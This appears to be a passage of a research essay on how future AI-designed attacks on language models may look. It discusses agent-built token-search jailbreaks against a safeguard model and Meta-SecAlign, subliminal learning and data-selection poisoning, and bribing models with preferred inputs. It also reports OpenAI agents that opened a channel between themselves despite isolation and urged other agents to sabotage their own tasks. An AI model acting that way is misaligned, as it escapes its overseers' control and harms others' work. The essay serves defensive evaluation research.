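| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 50 | 82% | 100% |

The 80% comes from the second of two independent runs against the safeguard model. The first reached 75%, so the gain over earlier methods does not depend on one lucky run. The Meta-SecAlign result is more surprising, because the agents designed the algorithms without using that model. They had worked on three small models, trying to make each one output ten random tokens. The algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign but still had to search for each string using that model's own gradients, which distinguishes this result from attack transfer, where the strings themselves carry over.

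The comparison with earlier methods was stricter for Meta-SecAlign than for the safeguard model. For Meta-SecAlign, the researchers tuned the earlier methods' settings with standard software, giving each candidate method 100 trials, and one of these tuned methods reached the 82%. They report no such tuning for the safeguard model, so part of the gain from 47.5% to 80% may come from better settings. On the random-token task, one of the agents' two best algorithms had a slightly higher loss than plain GCG on Llama 2, although it did much better on average over five models.

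### How much did the agents invent?

*Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithms from its agents, which mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings. The few new ideas were ways to help a stalled search progress, such as changing some tokens at random. Claude and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, separately arrived at the same combination of two known methods.

Claude and GPT-5.5 both did much worse without the full library of earlier methods. When Claude started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on the practice task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. In its restricted run, Claude also found and used another published method online, so even that result relied on earlier work.

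The researchers regard their results as a lower bound, because the agents could only run complete attacks and had no good way to examine partial ideas. They also think the potential for serious misuse is limited, because the algorithms need white-box access. To design an attack, an agent used five graphics processors and a standard subscription costing at most $200, although the final tests on the larger models needed more powerful hardware. This low cost counts against the prediction that expense would stop outsiders from breaking one defence after another, at least where a defence's weights are public.

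### What the algorithms found

The strings that worked on the safeguard model are largely unreadable. They mix scripts, code symbols and what looks like spam from Chinese gambling sites. The word "analysis", which also marks the start of the model's reasoning, appears often. Like GCG's suffixes, these strings are mostly noise with a few meaningful pieces.

Many of the strings that worked on Meta-SecAlign are easier to interpret. They contain noise, but also instructions to answer with "Hacked" or to put the word in a certain place, much as a person might write. The researchers printed eight chosen examples, so we don't know how typical they are. They point out that the earlier study of token search under an n-gram perplexity filter also found more interpretable suffixes for adversarially trained models. Such training may remove many of the accidental weaknesses but leave the model's basic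 tendency to follow instructions. But the objective also differed, and asking for a single English word is much easier than saying in a few words why a filter should skip its reasoning. The algorithms differed too, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

Some of these strings might not work for an attacker who can only submit text. The algorithms edited token numbers directly, and the final test used those same numbers. If someone pastes the string into a chat window, the software may divide it into different tokens. Readable attacks written in ordinary sentences don't have this problem.

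In the practice task, the agents had 15 input tokens to make a model output a target of 10 random tokens. The target fit inside the input, so a person would probably just ask the model to repeat it. Most of the agents kept refining their searches instead. Only GPT-5.5 took advantage of the extra room, and within eight attempts it started its search from an input that contained the target. Its average loss on new targets was 0.04, compared with 0.26 for Claude's best algorithm.

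The researchers wanted better search algorithms, so they excluded this shortcut and told GPT-5.5 not to use it. That was reasonable for their purpose, and on Meta-SecAlign the shortcut did worse than the tuned earlier methods. But the episode shows that a powerful token search can miss a solution that depends on understanding what the model does with its input. It also shows that the form of an attack depends on the assignment, since the researchers asked the agents for algorithms that produce token strings and the agents did not have the option of writing a persuasive message instead.

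### How AI agents write to each other

AI systems also write to each other for purposes other than attack. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces many of these messages in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR could also read the agents' private reasoning.

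The agents wrote the messages as directory names in a shared software store, mostly in capitals, with underscores between clipped English words. The first one on the main message board gave the name of a task and the number of a bug, followed by "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which meant that no other part of the program used the bug's output and that the agent was looking for suggestions. Later messages were longer and denser, with times, abbreviations, agents' names and instructions for replying.

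METR's investigators found such entries hard to interpret without a lot of context, but other agents often seemed to understand them at once. METR suggests that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Some of the style is explained by the use of directory names as messages. For example, every message began with "zz" so that it would appear at the top of a list. But the agents also left out articles and verbs in their private reasoning, which had no such constraint.

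In some messages, agents acting as recruiters tried to persuade other agents to run experiments that would probably make the other agents fail their own tasks. One recruiter told an agent that it had already lost its chance of a valid score, that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The wording is odd, but the arguments would be familiar to human negotiators.

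These messages show that AI systems can drift away from ordinary prose without any token search, when they write for similar systems and people do not need to understand the text. A collection of expert-written inputs would contain little text in this style, although a patient reader can work out most of it. The messages are not optimized attacks, because no algorithm selected them from thousands of candidates, and METR did not test whether different wording would have changed what the recipients did.

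## Whether inputs from more capable AI will resemble expert writing or search output

AI systems that write attacks in their own words have so far produced readable text, while the token searches that AI agents design have returned mostly gibberish. More capable systems could use either method. Nobody can collect their inputs yet, so any claim about what they will look like is a forecast, and the evidence so far can support opposite forecasts.

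### The argument for expert writing

Language models learn to write from human text, so a model that attacks by picking the best of its own drafts will produce readable attacks. Readable attacks also break defended models and pass filters. This argument implies that future attacks will be readable, so inputs written by experts can represent them in tests.

The premise about human text describes a model's early training better than its later training. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and the clipped messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July 2026 show that a model's writing can drift far from human text when no person needs to read it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models now also write training data for other models, filter it and judge the results. A model trained on this data still learns from people,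 but less directly.

The premise about drafts holds for an attacker that samples from a fixed source, because choosing among N samples makes any class of text at most N times as likely. It doesn't cover an attacker that trains on its own successes. In an experiment that was not about attacks, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, researchers used reinforcement learning to find text that a model would strongly prefer in hypothetical comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 72B, this produced a list of pleasant sensations, including sunlight, fresh bread and the company of friends. Training against a model's responses can therefore leave text readable. The result is only modest evidence of this, because a penalty on unreadable text could also explain it, and the researchers may have printed their clearest examples.

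The best-supported premise in this argument is that readable attacks work. Nasr and colleagues built attackers that broke trained defences using plain English, and perplexity filters let such text through.

The weak step is the last one, from "readable" to "like what experts write", because a text can consist of ordinary sentences and still use a strategy that no expert has tried. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, models preferred inputs about cozy afternoons to inputs about curing cancer. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that models exposed to the optimized inputs became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised them more exposure. An attacker could use such a promise as a bribe. A red-teamer who reasons from what people want would probably not think of it,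 although anyone could understand it once it was written.

The researchers acknowledge that the models may only be performing emotions that training rewarded. This possibility matters a great deal for claims about wellbeing but little for security, since a bribe that works still gets the attacker an answer even if the model's emotions are performed.

GPT-Red independently found the fake chain of thought, the human contestants' most successful strategy, which is some evidence of overlap with experts. But we can't infer from one shared strategy how many others are not shared.

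### The argument for search output

AI agents can already build optimizers, and token search does well when the attacker can access the target model's gradients. If a capable system uses whatever works, its attacks on those models will be strings of tokens that no person would write.

The agents in *Claudini* beat the earlier algorithms, but they had a library of published methods and a clear score to improve. *Claudini* also describes a related benchmark on which agents did less well, where they had to break 75 defences for image classifiers. The best agents had a 75% success rate on defences written as hacking exercises and 21% on real ones. Agents' coding ability is improving quickly, so the 21% is a poor guide to how future systems will do.

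The premise about gradients is true, but searches that use gradients can produce prose as well as strings of tokens. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested several search methods on the same problem. A model with hidden instructions to love a certain animal had continued 10,000 sequences of numbers. Given only the numbers, each method searched for instructions that made those continuations as probable as possible.

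Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first uses gradients to optimize a block of continuous vectors that replaces the instructions. It then prompts the model to put these vectors into words, samples many possible sentences, and extends those with the lowest loss.

| Source of the instructions | Loss on the numbers | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.523 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini, guessing from examples and scores | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |
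| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| The hidden originals | 0.410 | – |

GCG returned gibberish, while SALVE's instructions were about as fluent as the originals and fitted the numbers better than GCG's. So a search with full white-box access can do better by staying in prose. But this puzzle favours prose, because English instructions generated the numbers, and Hu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, no other instructions fit better. There is no similar guarantee that the best jailbreak for a given model is readable.

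The result for GPT-5.4-mini also counts against the argument for expert writing. This model worked somewhat as a human expert would, by reading examples and scores and guessing what might do better. On average, its instructions fitted worse than no instructions. One printed example told the target to be a strict solver of number puzzles. SALVE's successful instructions were just as readable, but GPT-5.4-mini did not find them by guessing.

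Even if a capable system uses what works, its inputs could resemble either expert writing or search output, because both kinds have worked. On Meta-SecAlign, the agents' token search and the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues, which worked in prose, both succeeded almost every time, though on different tasks. The prose search needs less compute. *Claudini* allowed 10¹⁸ operations for a search against the 70-billion-parameter version. Such a model uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations to process one token, so the same budget would cover about 7,000 queries of 1,000 tokens each. The prose search typically needed between 13 and 110 queries for its first success. This comparison leaves out the compute for running the attacker model, but the gap is large enough to cover a good deal of it.

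An attacker outside the company also has no access to a closed commercial model's gradients. Strings found on open models transfer unevenly, and perplexity filters often catch them. The argument for search output is strongest where these obstacles are absent, for example when an AI system has obtained the target's weights or is attacking a safety classifier whose inputs nobody reads. It is also stronger for targets that have become hard to persuade, because an attacker has no reason to choose gibberish while other methods work but might try it if its prose keeps failing.

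### Readable text with hidden effects

The two arguments leave out a third possibility, that a text could read normally but affect a model for reasons unrelated to its meaning. An expert could not write such a text on purpose, so only a search or a training process would find it.

The best-known candidate is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Hu and colleagues took their puzzle from it. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and software discards any answer that contains something other than numbers. Researchers then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the numbers alone. The student often names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

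How often a student names the cat depends heavily on the training method. In one test by Feng and colleagues, with 25,800 sequences, the student did so 3% of the time when training could adjust all its weights and 87% of the time with the narrowest form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA trains a small add-on whose rank limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can take.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues conclude from such differences that the effect is fragile. They report that it peaks at a middle LoRA rank and disappears when training adjusts all the weights. It also depends on context. One student gave an answer containing "wolf" 97.9% of the time when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but 13.0% when the researchers removed the instructions.

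Feng and colleagues dispute the peak. Once they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily as the rank rose. They could also produce it at high ranks by penalizing large changes to the weights or by adding more examples, so it isn't specific to LoRA. Their account is more convincing on this point because it explains both sets of results. The effect still depends on context, however. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect but finds that its strength varies with the trait, the task and the model, and that a Ministral model shows none.

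The hidden content can be a skill as well as a preference, such as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a teacher model's unrelated output raised a student model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state, raised it only to 48.8%.

For simpler traits, a steering vector does seem to explain most of the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's instructions act much like such a vector and that training gives the student a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. This also helps explain why the effect is weak between different models, which represent the same concept differently. A vector from an OLMo model made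 the numbers written by a similarly instructed Qwen model harder to predict.

These results show that harmless-looking text can carry information that people cannot see. They are much weaker evidence about adversarial inputs, because the student model changes through training on thousands of examples, while the target of a jailbreak or prompt injection processes one text with its weights fixed. The closest evidence for a model with fixed weights comes from Best-of-N jailbreaking, where details of spelling affect success in unexplained ways, but those prompts look garbled rather than harmless.

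The third possibility is more practical for an attacker who can influence training data. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also studied, nobody writes any new text. The method starts from an existing collection in which each prompt p comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻. For a hidden instruction s, it gives each pair the score

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

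The score is high if the instruction shifts the teacher further towards the preferred response. Training a student on the highest-scoring pairs can give it the trait in the instruction, even though every pair is ordinary text from a public dataset and the influence comes only from which pairs the method kept.

SALVE reliably recovered the hidden instruction, as a readable prompt, from such selections. It also identified the trait in some sets of numbers that had no effect on the student model, so developers could use it to check data before training. No comparable tool exists for checking a single message as a model reads it, though testers can reword the message and see whether it still works.

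### Text that nobody meant as an attack

In the original form of subliminal learning, nobody designs the numbers to influence the student. The same could be true of the many reports, code comments and emails that AI systems write for other AI systems. These texts are not adversarial inputs, because no person or algorithm chose them to make a model misbehave. But training does select for something, usually a high rating from a judge or success at a task.

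Suppose a developer trains a model to write summaries and uses a second model to rate them. Training makes the first model more likely to produce whatever raises the rating, which includes accuracy but also a confident tone and any phrase the second model overrates. If a model similar to the second one later has to decide whether the work is finished or safe to release, the same features may influence its decision, even if the first model has no intention to deceive. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues obtained by training for high reward-model scores is an extreme case, although it depended on a scrambled vocabulary that ordinary writers do not have.

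The wellbeing experiment shows a similar spillover with a different objective. The Center for AI Safety trained its inputs only to win "A or B" comparisons, but they also changed how models described their own state and how positive their later answers sounded. If the change in willingness to comply that Gioino describes has the same cause, optimizing for approval can weaken refusals as a side effect. The wellbeing experiment pushed one preference to an extreme, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be for ordinary AI writing.

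Some unintended influence may be easier to see than it first appears. In a variant of subliminal learning called phantom transfer, a teacher model favours something, such as the United Kingdom, while answering everyday questions. A filter, aided by a judge model told what to look for, then removes any answer that refers to it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. But Feng and colleagues report that these answers kept subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading them. These traces may also explain why phantom transfer, unlike subliminal learning from numbers, works well between different models.

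Expert red-teamers write texts to cause a failure, so their inputs contain no examples of accidental influence. To test for such influence, testers could take a trained model's ordinary output, have a different model restate the same facts, and check whether readers reach different decisions from the two versions.

### Would the strongest inputs look strange?

Some writers on AI risk expect trained systems to have blind spots that only a powerful search would find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay about adversarial examples in image classifiers, quotes a 2018 comment by one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", inputs on which they break the intended rule, and he thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them all. He also thought a sufficiently intelligent system could find these inputs.

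Yudkowsky's squiggles would resemble typical training examples, much as an adversarial photograph still looks like a photograph. His claim is therefore at least as consistent with readable text that has hidden effects as it is with gibberish, though people sometimes take it to mean that the inputs would look bizarre.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that classifying every slightly altered image correctly probably takes a larger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both. Later experiments give this view some support. Gaziv and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist small changes, which removed their more accidental weaknesses, and then searched for larger changes that still fooled them. These larger changes also altered what people reported seeing when they viewed the images for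 up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

If language models behave the same way, attacks on better-trained models should look more like human writing. Agents' algorithms found partly interpretable strings that work against Meta-SecAlign, which hints at this. But the analogy is loose, because Gaziv and colleagues could limit attacks to small changes in pixels, and text has no equally natural limit. A commenter on the essay also objects that adversarial training may only suppress particular features without fixing the underlying problem.

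In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AI systems will steer towards outcomes that people find pointless and alien. Their argument is about outcomes, but it suggests that the inputs a system most prefers would also seem alien to us. The results in *AI Wellbeing* are mixed. When the researchers optimized images pixel by pixel, the ones models preferred looked like noise to people, though the models described them as kittens, pandas and smiling families. The preferred text was readable and its subject familiar, but the preference itself was strange, because in contrived settings models chose such a string over saving a human life.

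The search method explains much of this difference. A search over images can adjust every pixel slightly, while the text came from a language model. Sampling from a face generator gives realistic faces, but changing an image to maximize a face detector's score may produce something that looks nothing like a face. A forecast that the strongest inputs will look strange is therefore incomplete without the search method used to find them.

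### What each view predicts

The three views differ most clearly when the attacker's access is fixed.

| View | White-box access | Black-box access, many queries | Black-box access, few queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writing | Known strategies in prose, because they already work | Known strategies, refined against the target | Polished versions of known strategies |
| Search output | Token strings optimized on the target | Strings from open models, or odd text found from scores alone | Ready-made strings, which often fail |
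| Readable text with hidden effects | Normal text that stops working when reworded | The same, but less reliable | Little beyond ordinary persuasion, unless the attacker has a close copy of the target |

Under all three views, prose is usually the best choice for an attacker with few queries. The views differ on attackers with white-box access, for whom both token strings and prose have worked so far. A rewording test would help to distinguish the first view from the third. If an attack keeps its success rate after another model rewords it without changing its content, it works through its meaning, and an expert could in principle have found it. If the rate collapses, the attack depended on its exact wording. Testers would also need to reword expert attacks for comparison, because experts polish their wording too.

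### Three standards for a proxy

A developer can use expert-written inputs as a proxy for future AI attacks. The proxy might cover the same failures, so that fixing what experts find also fixes what AI attackers would find. It might rank models in the same order, so that the model that better resists experts also better resists AI attackers. Or a good result on the proxy might put an upper bound on how often an AI attacker could succeed. A proxy can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

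Success rates alone don't show which attacks an attacker can find, because two attackers who each break half of the scenarios may break the same half or opposite halves. GPT-Red and the contestants used some of the same strategies, which suggests that GPT-Red covers some of the readable prompt injections. It probably covers almost none of the token strings or accidental influence.

Ranking models is a less demanding use of a proxy, because the proxy can find different failures and still put the models in the right order. No study described so far was designed to measure this for future attackers, but two earlier comparisons of human-written and automated attacks provide a rough check. Li and colleagues tested four defences against people and against six algorithms. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite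 ones. For four open models in *HarmBench* (Zephyr, Vicuna, Llama 2 and R2D2), the rank correlation between results for human-designed jailbreaks and GCG is also 0.8.

With only four items, a random order would reach at least 0.8 one time in six. In both cases, though, the two sets of attacks agreed on which two systems were weakest and disagreed on which was strongest, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing between well-defended models. Fixed tests also can't rank strong models that all score nearly 100%, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 97% on several of the company's prompt-injection benchmarks. Expert-written inputs can therefore support a rough ranking, mainly by identifying weak models, and newly written attacks will do this better than old ones.

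A bound on the model's failure rate is the hardest standard to meet. If n independent attempts all fail, their success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 failed attempts would put it below 0.1%. Expert attempts are not independent, since a few people make most of them and reuse their own ideas, so the real bound is looser. More importantly, the bound applies only to the kinds of attempts the experts made.

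To extend the limit to an AI attacker, a developer needs an assumption about how it differs from experts. One such assumption is that all attacks can be sorted into kinds, each with a fixed success rate, and that the AI attacker uses no kind more than K times as often as experts do. If the experts' success rate per attempt is p, the AI attacker's is then at most K·p. With p at 0.1%, the limit is 10% if K is 100, but 100% if K is 1,000, which rules nothing out. No finite K is large enough if the AI attacker uses a kind of attack that experts never use, such as a token string or a readable text with a hidden effect.

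Expert-written inputs can set a lower bound on the failure rate, because an attacker who can do everything the experts did will break at least the scenarios they broke. To learn more about how high the rate could be, developers have to attack the model with the strongest automated methods available. *Claudini* argues that the minimum standard for evaluating a defence should be testing it with agents that design attacks specifically for it. Even a defence that passes such a test has only withstood the searches those agents ran.
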